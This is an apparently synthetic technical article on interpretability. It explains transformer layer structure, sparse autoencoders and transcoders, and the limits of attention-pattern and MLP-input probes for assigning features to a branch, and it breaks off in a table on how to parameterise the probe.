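# Testing whether language-model features belong to attention or to the MLP: attention-pattern probes and MLP-input probes

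## Branches, features and the two probes

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention branch, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) branch, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer such models, describe the vectors inside them as sums of features, which are learned directions that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "this token is a surname". Some methods also sort features by branch, with one group meant for attention and another for the MLP.

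Two probes can test whether features belong to the attention branch or the MLP branch. Using only the features, one tries to predict where the model attends, and the other tries to reconstruct the MLP's input vector. The interpretation of either result depends on how the branches are connected within a layer and on what "belong" was meant to claim.

### One layer in equations

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) popularised describing the transformer in terms of its residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector at position $t$ as it enters a layer, written $x_t$, is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A branch "reads" from the stream by applying a linear projection to it, and "writes" to the stream by adding a vector to it.

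The attention branch consists of several heads that run in parallel. Before a head reads the stream, the model normalises the vector (an operation written LN, which rescales it to a standard size). The head then computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value:

$$q_t = W_Q\,\mathrm{LN}(x_t), \qquad k_s = W_K\,\mathrm{LN}(x_s), \qquad v_s = W_V\,\mathrm{LN}(x_s)$$

Each matrix has $d_{\text{head}}$ rows and $d_{\text{model}}$ columns. In the standard setup, which *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also uses, $d_{\text{head}}$ is $d_{\text{model}}$ divided by the number of heads in a layer. For example, GPT-2 small has a 768-dimensional residual stream and 12 heads per layer, so $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64.

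Loosely, the query encodes what position $t$ is looking for and the key encodes what position $s$ has to offer. Their dot product is the attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad s \le t$$

The matrix $A$ is the head's attention pattern. Row $t$ holds the weights that position $t$ gives to itself and to earlier positions. The softmax makes each row sum to 1, so a weight can fall because another position's score rose.

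The head mixes the values according to these weights, an output matrix $W_O$ maps the mixture back to full size, and the layer adds up the heads $h$ and puts the total into the stream:

$$m_t = x_t + \sum_h W_O^h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\, v^h_s$$

Now the MLP takes its turn. It reads a normalised copy of the updated vector, and its output goes into the stream as well:

$$u_t = \mathrm{LN}(m_t), \qquad x'_t = m_t + \mathrm{MLP}(u_t)$$

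The vector $u_t$ is the MLP input, which one of the two probes is meant to reconstruct, and $x'_t$ is the input to the next layer. *MoRFI* (2026) writes the layer in the same order, with one normalisation before each branch.

Not every model follows this order. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) points out that the Pythia models, which are widely used in interpretability research, compute the two branches in parallel. Their MLP input is $x_t$, which doesn't include what attention adds in the same layer. Anyone who runs an MLP-input probe therefore has to check which of the two vectors the model feeds to its MLP.

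Elhage and colleagues also stress that where a head attends and what information it moves are separate operations. The first depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and the second on $W_V$ and $W_O$. A feature can therefore matter to the attention branch by helping to determine where a head attends or by being part of the information the head moves. The attention pattern $A$ reflects only the first role, so a feature that heads copy between positions without it affecting where they attend leaves no trace in $A$.

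### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Features come from a dictionary, a learned set of directions that writes an activation vector as a sum of a few active entries. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder. In the version of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the feature directions $d_i$ in those proportions:

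$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most features are off on most tokens. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction, the second punishes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The dictionary normally has more directions than the vector has dimensions. The reason is a hypothesis called superposition, on which a network packs more features into a space than the space has axes and gets away with it because few of them are active at once. Bricken and colleagues took an MLP layer with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries for it with anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token.

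A transcoder has nearly the same architecture and a different target. Where an autoencoder reproduces its own input, the transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues takes the MLP input and imitates the MLP's output:

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(u)-\mathrm{TC}(u)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z(u)\rVert_1$$

Here $z(u)$ is the vector of feature activations and $\mathrm{TC}(u)$ is the output the decoder computes from it. Suppose $u$ has a large component along some direction that does not affect the MLP's output. Representing that direction lowers the loss of an autoencoder trained on $u$, but not the loss of a transcoder. So a set of features can describe an MLP's computation very well and still reconstruct its input poorly. Training on the MLP's output instead of its input does not seem to make features less interpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features from each kind of dictionary in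 Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each feature came from. They judged 41 of the transcoder features interpretable and 38 of those from an autoencoder trained on MLP inputs, though the difference means little with samples this small.

### What "branch-specific" can mean

We call a feature branch-specific if one branch uses it and the other does not, or uses it much less. This definition is about use, but in practice researchers apply the label on three different grounds, which can give conflicting answers for the same feature.

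A feature is sometimes assigned to a branch because that branch *wrote* it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trains dictionaries on what attention layers add to the residual stream, so the resulting features are attention features in this sense. But once a vector is in the stream, any later component can read it, starting with the MLP of the same layer. Knowing which branch wrote a feature also reveals little about how attention patterns form. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried dictionaries of this kind in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic's interpretability team, and reported that the dictionaries do not help with that question.

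A different claim, and the one closest to the definition, is that the branch *reads* the feature. For attention, Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, normalise a feature's decoder direction and multiply it by the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads. The query result measures how an active feature changes what its position attends to. The key result measures how the feature changes how much later positions attend to its position. Liu and Deng note that a feature can have a precise role in routing attention without matching any recognisable word, so a person who judges the feature by its apparent meaning can miss that role entirely.

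Liu and Deng also describe the dictionary's encoder as reading from the stream and its decoder as writing to it. Here the terms refer to the dictionary, which is not part of the model. The question of which branch uses a feature is about the model's own weights.

The last ground is that the feature was trained with a loss tied to the branch. Transcoders are the obvious example for the MLP. For attention, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a sparse replacement for whole attention layers. Two other projects model the attention pattern itself. Jermyn and colleagues pass a head's queries and keys through separate encoders, let the $i$-th query feature interact only with the $i$-th key feature, and penalise the squared error between the resulting pattern and the real one. A project from the ML Alignment & Theory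 Scholars programme, *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, trains a query dictionary and a key dictionary on GPT-2 small to jointly reproduce a layer's attention patterns.

That second project also gives some reason to look for a division of features by branch. Its dictionaries had 2,400 features each, and although 80% to 95% of these went dead in training, the reconstructed patterns were still close to the originals. When the researchers instead trained dictionaries for ordinary reconstruction of the queries and keys, they needed about 16,000 features to get comparable patterns. They take this to mean that much of the variation in the residual stream makes no difference to where a given layer attends. They add that they spent little time on the comparison and probably did not train the 16,000-feature dictionaries optimally, so the ratio is rough.

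Still, a loss determines only what training rewards. Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders, which extend the transcoder so that features can move between positions along the model's own attention patterns. When the target was the residual stream after the whole layer, many features attended only to their own token, which the researchers took to mean that those features do MLP-like work. Far fewer features did this when the target was the attention output alone, even though the model was the same. A feature can be labeled "attention" because of the loss, even when the model's MLP relies on the same direction every time it appears.

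Restricting a dictionary to one branch has a precedent in vision. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on single convolutional branches of the image classifier InceptionV1, and Bozoukov (2025) extended the approach to later layers in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*. Gorton later trained a dictionary across all the branches of one layer and found that many features were spread over several branches. Even the feature most specialised to the branch under study had only about 80% of its weight there.

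### The two probes, with one feature followed through both

Both probes are small models that take frozen feature activations as input. The attention-pattern probe learns to predict the attention patterns $A$, and the MLP-input probe learns to reconstruct the MLP input $u_t$. "Frozen" means that training updates the probe but not the dictionary, so a good score has to come from information the features already carried.

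No paper seems to introduce these two probes as a pair. Their design draws on two separate lines of work, the pattern-matching dictionaries just described and autoencoders trained on MLP inputs. Both of those train the features themselves to match the target, whereas a probe measures how much of the target existing features determine.

In the sentence "Maria phoned the plumber, and when the bell rang Maria ran downstairs", a feature that marks a repeated name is active only on the second "Maria". An MLP processes one position at a time, so it could not detect the repetition from that token's embedding alone. Some attention head must first have moved information about the earlier occurrence to that position. Attention therefore helped write this feature, whichever branch later reads it.

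Suppose the layer contains an induction head, which is Elhage and colleagues' name for a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. On the second "Maria", this head attends to "phoned". Suppose also that when nothing repeats, it puts most of its weight on the first token of the text, as heads commonly do when they have no match to attend to. The attention-pattern probe receives the feature activations at every position and has to predict the head's attention row for the second "Maria". As an invented example, let the true weight on "phoned" be 0.6. The probe predicts 0.5 with the repeated-name feature and 0.1 without it, because the other features don't indicate that the head has shifted its weight away from the first token.

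The feature signals that the head should look back, but features at the earlier positions have to determine where. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a real model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the heads involved, features for "Mary" on the querying token interact with features on the earlier token that mean "the token after 'Mary'". A separate pair of features, both representing the name of an aunt or uncle, also adds to the attention score. In a shorter prompt about an Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of the relevant heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. An attention-pattern probe therefore needs access to features at both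 ends of each pair of positions.

The MLP-input probe uses the same activations but has a simpler task, because it only involves one position. If the repeated-name feature contributes a component of length 3 (again an invented number) to the MLP input at the second "Maria", a probe given the feature's activation can add that component to its reconstruction. Without that activation or another feature that could stand in for it, the omission adds $3^2 = 9$ to the squared error. In GPT-2 small, the normalised vector has a squared length of about 768, ignoring the learned rescaling that follows normalisation, so the loss is roughly 1.2%. The same feature determined most of one head's row in the attention probe. Raw scores from the two probes are therefore not on a common scale, and a small drop in reconstruction is weak evidence that the MLP does not use a feature.

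A test usually covers whole feature groups, each the part of a dictionary claimed to serve one branch, and runs both probes on both groups. If the claim is right, the attention group should be better at predicting attention patterns and the MLP group should be better at reconstructing the MLP input. But the layer's wiring can guarantee a high score whether or not the branch uses the features. And if the two groups were trained with different losses, the probes may only detect that difference.

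### Two names already taken

The terms "attention probes" and "MLP probes" currently refer to methods other than the ones described here. EleutherAI's *attention probes* are classifiers that read a model's hidden states over a whole text. They use a small attention layer of their own to weight each token, then combine the weighted tokens into one answer, such as whether a prompt is a jailbreak attempt. The weights come from a query that the probe learns for its task, so they need not resemble the attention pattern of any head in the model.

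*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) formally defines "attention probe" and "MLP probe" in work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its MLP probe passes each token's hidden state through a small nonlinear network and averages the results into a single score, whereas a linear probe would take a weighted sum of the coordinates. Both the MLP probe and the attention probe predict labels such as "harmful" or "benign" rather than reconstructing anything inside the language model. In these established names, "attention" and "MLP" describe how the probe is built, whereas in "attention-pattern probe" and "MLP-input probe" they identify the part of the language model that supplies the target. An MLP-input probe may therefore be purely linear.

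## What follows from the architecture alone

A layer computes its attention patterns and its MLP input deterministically from the same vectors, so a good enough description of those vectors predicts both. Any difference between an attention feature and an MLP feature must therefore come from the limits placed on the probe or from the directions that each branch's weights read.

### Both targets come from the same vectors

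Let $X$ be the sequence of residual-stream vectors entering a layer, one per position. By the layer's equations, $X$ determines every head's attention pattern and, through the attention output, the MLP input $u_t$.

The MLP input at position $t$ contains whatever the attention heads fetched from earlier positions, so $x_t$ alone does not determine it. Order also matters, because many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Kamath and colleagues point out that this brings positional information into the attention scores that the residual stream need not contain. A probe for such a model therefore needs each vector's position as well as the vector itself.

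Now let $F$ be the feature activations that a dictionary computes from $X$, and let $Y$ be either target. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that computing on data cannot add information about anything else:

$$I(Y;F) \le I(Y;X) = H(Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and $H(Y)$ is the total uncertainty about the target. The equality on the right holds because $X$ determines $Y$. If $X$ can be recovered from $F$, the inequality also becomes an equality, and the features fully determine both the attention patterns and the MLP inputs. This is true regardless of which loss produced the features or how they are labeled.

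Real dictionaries lose some information, but a nearly lossless one comes close to this limit if the probe decodes the features back into approximate residual vectors and then applies the layer's own weights. For example, if the decoding error raises one pre-softmax attention score by 0.2 at a position that should receive a weight of 0.6, the predicted weight becomes about 0.65. Errors do more damage along directions that a head amplifies, so a low average reconstruction error doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for every head. Still, any general-purpose sparse autoencoder with good reconstruction should do well on both targets with this kind of probe.

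Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used the same inequality against ordinary probing, where researchers predict properties such as part of speech from a model's internal vectors. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about part of speech as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues called this assumption mild, because there are only countably many sentences and the vector space is continuous.

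Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in a standard decoder-only transformer, two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last token. The components are smooth functions of the parameters, so the parameter settings that give two different prompts the same final vector form a set of measure zero, and random initialisation followed by gradient descent lands in that set with probability zero. Two different prompts also almost surely differ in their full set of vectors at any one layer, since those vectors determine the final one. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same final vector.

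Their algorithm SIPIT recovers the exact prompt from the hidden vectors at one layer. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed vector, then moves to the second position, and so on. A probe with that ability could recover the text from the residual stream, run the language model on it and report any attention pattern in any layer, so its perfect score would give no evidence about what a feature is for.

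The theorem covers the residual stream and does not automatically extend to features. Nikolaou and colleagues list non-smooth activation functions among the ways to create collisions, and most sparse autoencoders use one, the ReLU. If every feature in a group is inactive on two tokens, a probe given only that group cannot distinguish them. Over a long passage, though, even a small group will usually produce a sequence of activations that no other passage in the dataset shares. The group then identifies the passage and, in the information-theoretic sense, contains everything about both targets, so an "attention group" and an "MLP group" would tie.

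### Usable information and the choice of probe

The tie doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give the example of a code that assigns each sentence an arbitrary unique integer. The code has the same mutual information with any linguistic property as the vectors of the language model BERT, but it is useless. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty of inverting a model to the computation, since the answer is already unique.

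Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that takes effort into account. Fix a class $\mathcal V$ of permitted probes. The uncertainty that remains about $Y$ is whatever the best probe in the class cannot remove:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid F)=\inf_{g\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log g[F](Y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(F\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid F)$$

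The term $g[F](Y)$ is the probability that probe $g$, given the features, assigns to the true target, and $\varnothing$ means that the probe receives no features. The difference between the two uncertainties is the $\mathcal V$-information from $F$ to $Y$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear predictions with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, it equals $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) times the total variance of the target. The $R^2$ of a linear MLP-input probe is therefore a measure of the information that linear probes can use.

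$\mathcal V$-information is attractive mainly because it can violate the data-processing inequality, meaning that computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues use encryption as their example. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but decrypting the message makes those plans far easier to predict. Two lossless dictionary codes for the same residual stream can therefore differ in how easily a simple probe extracts an attention pattern from them.

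A claim that one group of features predicts attention patterns better than another has to specify the class of probe. Suppose the attention group closes 80% of the gap between a baseline and perfect prediction of the patterns with a simple probe, while the MLP group closes 40%, but both close 95% when the probe is a large network. These results are compatible, because the two groups contain nearly the same information about the patterns, but a simple probe can extract more of it from the attention group.

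Strong probes make feature groups harder to compare because they drive both groups' scores towards the same ceiling. Pimentel and colleagues argued for the strongest probe available, but their goal was to estimate mutual information, and a stronger probe gives a tighter estimate. Hewitt and colleagues instead treat the form of the probe as a hypothesis about how the representation encodes a property, and they decline to name one correct form. In a test of branches, the model's own weights suggest one. A head computes its scores by multiplying a linear function of one position with a linear function of another, so a probe of that form tests whether the features present the pattern in a way a head could use. An MLP begins with a linear map, which suggests a linear probe for its input. These probes can show only that a branch could read the information in the features, and finding out whether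 it does requires examining the actual model's weights.

### What softmax discards

Attention patterns are a lossy summary of attention scores. Adding the same constant $c$ to every score in a row multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by $e^c$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_{t,s}+c}}{\sum_r e^{S_{t,r}+c}}=\frac{e^{S_{t,s}}}{\sum_r e^{S_{t,r}}}$$

Attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5. Raising only the middle score by 1 changes the weights to about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The pattern therefore shows the differences between scores in a row but not their common level.

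Some of a head's parameters therefore have no effect on its output. Many models add a learned bias vector to every key. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, prove that this bias adds the same amount to every score in a row, so the softmax cancels it. They also replaced the key biases of four trained models with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5. Across 100 sentences, the final hidden states changed by at most 0.0001 in absolute value, because of rounding. With random key biases, a RoBERTa-large model kept its accuracy of 96.4% on a sentiment task. Random query biases cut the accuracy to 70.1%, and random value biases cut it to 49.1%, about the level of guessing.

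The same cancellation affects features. Write each normalised residual vector as a part $c$ that all positions share plus a part $z_t$ of its own, and let $W = W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The score is then

$$(c+z_t)^\top W(c+z_s)=\underbrace{c^\top Wc+z_t^\top Wc}_{\text{same for every }s}+c^\top Wz_s+z_t^\top Wz_s$$

The first two terms are constant along each row of attention scores, so they cancel in the softmax. A feature on the querying token therefore affects the pattern only through the last term, by interacting with something that differs between the earlier positions. A feature on an attended token also acts through the third term, which raises or lowers that token's score equally for every query and can reshape the whole pattern. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) builds on an effect like that of the third term. It adds a learned score to each token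 before the softmax, which multiplies that token's unnormalised weight by the same factor for every query.

The repeated-name feature on the second "Maria" could therefore have a strong effect on the head's query without changing the attention pattern. If that effect raised the scores of "phoned", "plumber" and "bell" equally, the attention row would stay the same, and no probe of patterns could detect the feature's contribution. The algebra assumes that position does not enter the dot product. With rotary embeddings, a shared part of the keys is rotated differently at each position, so the terms that cancel above generally no longer cancel.

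Attention patterns also don't determine a head's queries and keys. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix and the key matrix by its inverse transpose leaves every score unchanged, a symmetry Morrow (2026) works through in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*. A probe with separate query and key maps can therefore reproduce a head's pattern perfectly while its maps look nothing like the head's. Only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ can be compared, and the comparison must account for softmax ignoring constants added to a row of scores.

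*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) shows why features of a head's output may not reveal its attention pattern. The output is a weighted average of value vectors, and when the sequence has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions, many different weightings give the same average. With 1,024 tokens and 64-dimensional values, the alternatives span at least 959 dimensions, although weights close to zero leave little room to move along some of them, since no weight can be negative. Even if a dictionary reconstructed the head's output without error, a probe with only the output and the values might still be unable to tell which positions the head attended to.

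### The directions a head reads

A head's query and key matrices each have $d_{\text{head}}$ rows, so each responds to at most $d_{\text{head}}$ independent directions of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, that is 64 directions out of 768. The other 704 form the matrix's null space, so a change along any of them leaves the query or key unchanged. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, describe these null spaces as containing the information a head does not attend to.

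A feature whose direction lies in the null spaces of both a head's query and key matrices would have no effect on that head's attention pattern, regardless of the probe results. This seems to provide the clear criterion needed to label a feature as belonging to attention or to the MLP.

The dimension count is less restrictive for a whole layer than for a single head. GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and 12 times 64 is 768, so the query matrices of one layer can together read every direction in the stream, and so can the key matrices. If heads overlap, some directions go unread, but the architecture does not reserve any part of the stream for the MLP. In models with grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix, so the keys can read fewer directions. For example, a plausible model might have a 4,096-dimensional stream and eight key matrices of 128 rows each in every layer. A layer's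 keys then read at most 1,024 directions, and at least 3,072 dimensions cannot affect any key, though the queries may still read them.

Individual features rarely lie entirely inside or outside the subspace that an attention head reads. A random direction in 768 dimensions has on average 64/768, or about 8%, of its squared length inside a given 64-dimensional subspace. Most heads can therefore read part of most features, so whether a head reads a given feature is a matter of degree.

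Normalisation blurs the boundary further, because the length it divides by depends on everything in the vector. Menary and colleagues write the effect out for a vector made of a position part, a token part and a previous-token part. A head that reads only the position part receives

$$\frac{x_{\text{pos}}}{\lvert x_{\text{pos}}+x_{\text{type}}+x_{\text{prev-type}}\rvert}$$

and so the two parts it does not read still scale the one it does. Suppose a feature in the null space is perpendicular to the rest of the vector and 30% as long. It increases the total length by a factor of $\sqrt{1.09}\approx 1.044$ and shrinks everything the head reads by about 4%. On the querying token, this shrinks all the scores in the row by the same factor. Unlike an added constant, a common factor does not cancel in the softmax: the head spreads its attention a little more evenly.

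Menary and colleagues measured how much such disturbances could matter in transformers they had trained on addition problems. They added random noise to the lengths of the query, key and value vectors and looked at cases where a head had put at least 95% of its weight on one token. In their main model, 1% of those cases switched to a different token once the noise reached about 11%. In two other models, this took noise of 7.5% and 5.5%. The models were small and the interference was simulated, so these numbers do not transfer to a large language model. The results still suggest that "in the null space" usually means a weak influence on the pattern rather than none.

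### The MLP has almost no blind directions

No comparable null space exists for the MLP. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the first weight matrix therefore has 3,072 rows and 768 columns. For a direction to escape it, all 3,072 neurons would have to ignore that direction exactly. A random matrix of this shape has no such direction, and there is no obvious reason for training to create one, though anyone with the weights can check. (Models with the original form of LayerNorm do lose one direction, because the normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Both branches lose it.)

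It is therefore possible that no head in a layer can read a given feature when computing its attention pattern, but the MLP can almost always read it. The weights can show only that the MLP reads some directions more strongly than others.

An MLP-input probe does not capture even that difference, because its squared error depends only on the length of a missing component. Suppose two features each contribute a component of length 3 to $u_t$, and the MLP's first matrix multiplies the first component by 2 and the second by 0.1 (invented figures again). Omitting either adds 9 to the squared reconstruction error, but omitting the first changes the neurons' input by a vector of length 6, and omitting the second changes it by one of length 0.3. Because the neurons are nonlinear, a component also has no effect on the MLP's output at a given token if it reaches only neurons that are off there and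 would stay off without it.

### Inherited variance

The residual connection creates a larger problem for the MLP-input probe. In a sequential layer, the MLP reads $x_t$ plus $a_t$, the output that attention has just added. Elhage and colleagues observe that information written to the stream persists unless a later layer removes it. By the middle of a deep model, $x_t$ has accumulated the output of many layers, while $a_t$ comes from only one.

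Set the normalisation aside and suppose that $x_t$ carries 90% of the variance of $m_t = x_t + a_t$, and that $a_t$ carries an independent 10%. A code that represents $x_t$ perfectly and contains nothing about $a_t$ leaves only the second part unexplained:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(a_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(x_t)+\operatorname{Var}(a_t)} = 1-\frac{0.10}{1.00}=0.90$$

The code has inherited its score. The table works out the same sum for other invented codes, assuming a linear probe.

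| What the code represents | $R^2$ on the MLP input |
|---|---|
| All of $x_t$, nothing of attention's addition | 0.90 |
| 95% of the variance of $x_t$, nothing of the addition | 0.855 |
| Half the variance of $x_t$, all of the addition | 0.55 |
| Nothing of $x_t$, all of the addition | 0.10 |

The code in the third row captures the entire difference between the MLP's input and attention's input, yet it scores far below a code that captures none of that difference. Ranking feature groups by raw $R^2$ would therefore mostly rank them by how well they reconstruct the residual stream in general. The remaining 10% becomes visible only when a baseline that already has access to $x_t$ removes the inherited share.

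"Independent" here means independent of $x_t$ at the same position. Attention's addition is a function of the residual vectors at all positions, so a flexible probe with access to the whole sequence could recover it and reach an $R^2$ of 1, but a linear probe that works one position at a time cannot. In real models, $x_t$ and $a_t$ are likely to be correlated, because heads often attend to their own token or add much the same vector everywhere. If a linear probe could predict half the variance of $a_t$ from $x_t$, the first code in the table would rise to 0.95 even though it contains no features that attention wrote in this layer.

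### Parallel layers

GPT-J, like the Pythia models, runs its two branches in parallel:

$$x'_t = x_t + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x))_t + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x_t))$$

GPT-J uses a single normalisation for both branches. Pythia uses two, but they divide by the same length and differ only in their learned rescaling and shift of each coordinate. If no rescaling factor is zero, a linear map turns one branch's input into the other's exactly.

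The MLP-input probe then no longer tests anything specific to the MLP. Reconstructing the MLP's input is the same task as reconstructing attention's input, except for how heavily the error weights each coordinate. In the calculation above, the target then excludes what attention adds, and the first code scores 1.00. A high score shows that the features describe the residual stream well, and an attention group could get one as easily as an MLP group.

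The attention-pattern probe is unaffected, because heads compute their patterns from $x$ in either design.

### What each result implies

Neither probe shows that the model uses a feature. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in its axioms for explanations of neural networks. One pair of axioms requires an explanation's internal states to match the network's, and another requires the network's output to stay the same when parts of the explanation replace parts of the network. Probe results are closer to evidence of matching states. Showing that the model uses a feature requires an intervention such as ablation, which involves removing the feature and recording what changes. The conclusions below follow from the architecture, within that limit.

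| Result | What it implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-pattern probe succeeds | The features carry information about where the heads attend, in a form this class of probe can extract | Whether the heads read these features or others that correlate with them, and whether the MLP reads them too |
| Attention-pattern probe fails | The features lack something the patterns depend on, or the probe is too simple or poorly trained | Whether heads move the features between positions as values |
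| MLP-input probe succeeds, sequential layer | The features account for most of the variance in the MLP input | Whether they contain anything that attention has just added, and whether the MLP's output depends on them |
| MLP-input probe fails, sequential layer | The features miss directions with a lot of variance, or the probe is too simple or poorly trained | Whether the missing directions matter to the MLP's output |
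| MLP-input probe succeeds, parallel layer | The features reconstruct the residual stream that both branches read | Which branch, if either, uses them |
| MLP-input probe fails, parallel layer | The features miss variance present in both branches' input, or the probe is too simple or poorly trained | Whether either branch needs what is missing |

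## Predicting attention patterns from features

An attention-pattern probe scores pairs of positions much as an attention head does, but from frozen feature activations. Such a probe is fairly easy to build, but it is harder to decide what counts as good performance, because many heads produce nearly the same pattern for every text.

### Building the probe

A trained dictionary, run on the vectors entering the layer, gives each position $t$ a vector of activations $f_t$, most of them zero. These are saved with the head's true attention patterns. The features have to come from before the attention step, since anything computed afterwards already contains the result of the pattern that the probe is supposed to predict.

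For each query position $t$ and each key position $s \le t$, the probe computes a score:

$$\hat S_{t,s} = f_t^\top M f_s + c^\top f_s + b_{t-s} + e\,[s=1]$$

As in the model, a causal mask removes the positions after $t$, and a softmax turns each row of the remaining scores into weights $\hat A_{t,s}$. Each head has its own trained $M$, $c$, $b$ and $e$. The entry $M_{ij}$ sets how much feature $i$ on the querying token raises the score of a token that has feature $j$. The vector $c$ gives some features a bonus for every query, and $b_{t-s}$ depends only on the distance between the two positions. The number $e$ applies to the first token of the text, which needs its own term because its distance from the querying token differs in every row, so $b$ can't single it out.

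In the example of the second "Maria", the invented probe gave "phoned" a weight of 0.1 without the repeated-name feature and 0.5 with it. If the other scores in the row stay the same, the feature has to raise the score of "phoned" by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which moves the odds from 1:9 to even. Suppose the repeated-name feature has an activation of 2 on "Maria", and a feature meaning "this token follows a name" has an activation of 1.1 on "phoned". An entry of 1 in $M$ for this pair of features then adds $2 \times 1 \times 1.1 = 2.2$ to the score.

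The terms in this score follow closely from what heads compute. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) works with crosscoders, which are dictionaries that describe several layers at once. For attention, it proposes subtracting the mean activation at each position and training the dictionary on the remainder. The attention score then splits into four terms, much like those in the earlier algebra for the softmax, except that the mean varies with position. The product of the mean query and the mean key is therefore no longer constant, and gives the part of the pattern that depends only on position. In the probe, $b$ and $e$ represent that part, and $c$ and $M$ represent the two terms that depend on the key's features. The remaining term multiplies a text-specific query by a mean key, and is still usually almost constant along a row.

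The probe leaves out this last term, which is a mistake for some heads, because a feature on the querying token can make a head attend to the start of the text. The project that trained paired query and key dictionaries on GPT-2 small found such a query feature. It was active on a large share of tokens, and one of the key features it paired with most strongly was active only on the beginning-of-text marker. If the frozen dictionary has no feature for that marker, the probe needs an extra term $g^\top f_t\,[s=1]$.

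Rotary position embeddings can give the same two features a high score at distance 1 and a low score at distance 50, and adding one number per distance doesn't reproduce that. A probe for such a model can instead map the features to its own query and key vectors and rotate them by the model's angles.

The probe must be tested on whole documents it has never seen. A text of 256 tokens supplies 256 rows per head, but these rows share a topic and most of their tokens, so a random split by row would leak information from training into testing. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) trains linear probes on frozen representations from small transformers that infer the rules of cellular automata from examples. It puts each rule in only one of the training, validation and test sets. A similarly strict split for language could hold out names as well as documents. A held-out name such as "Maria" would then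 test whether the probe learned something about repetition in general.

### How much freedom to give the score

The matrix $M$ is where a probe can become too powerful. Suppose a dictionary for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. There are three obvious forms for $M$:

| Form of $M$ | Parameters in $M$ per head | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Full | about 604 million | Any query feature can interact with any key feature |
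| Low-rank, $M = U^\top V$ with rank 64 | about 3.1 million | Features interact through 64 learned pairs of directions |
| Diagonal | 24,576 | Each feature interacts only with itself |

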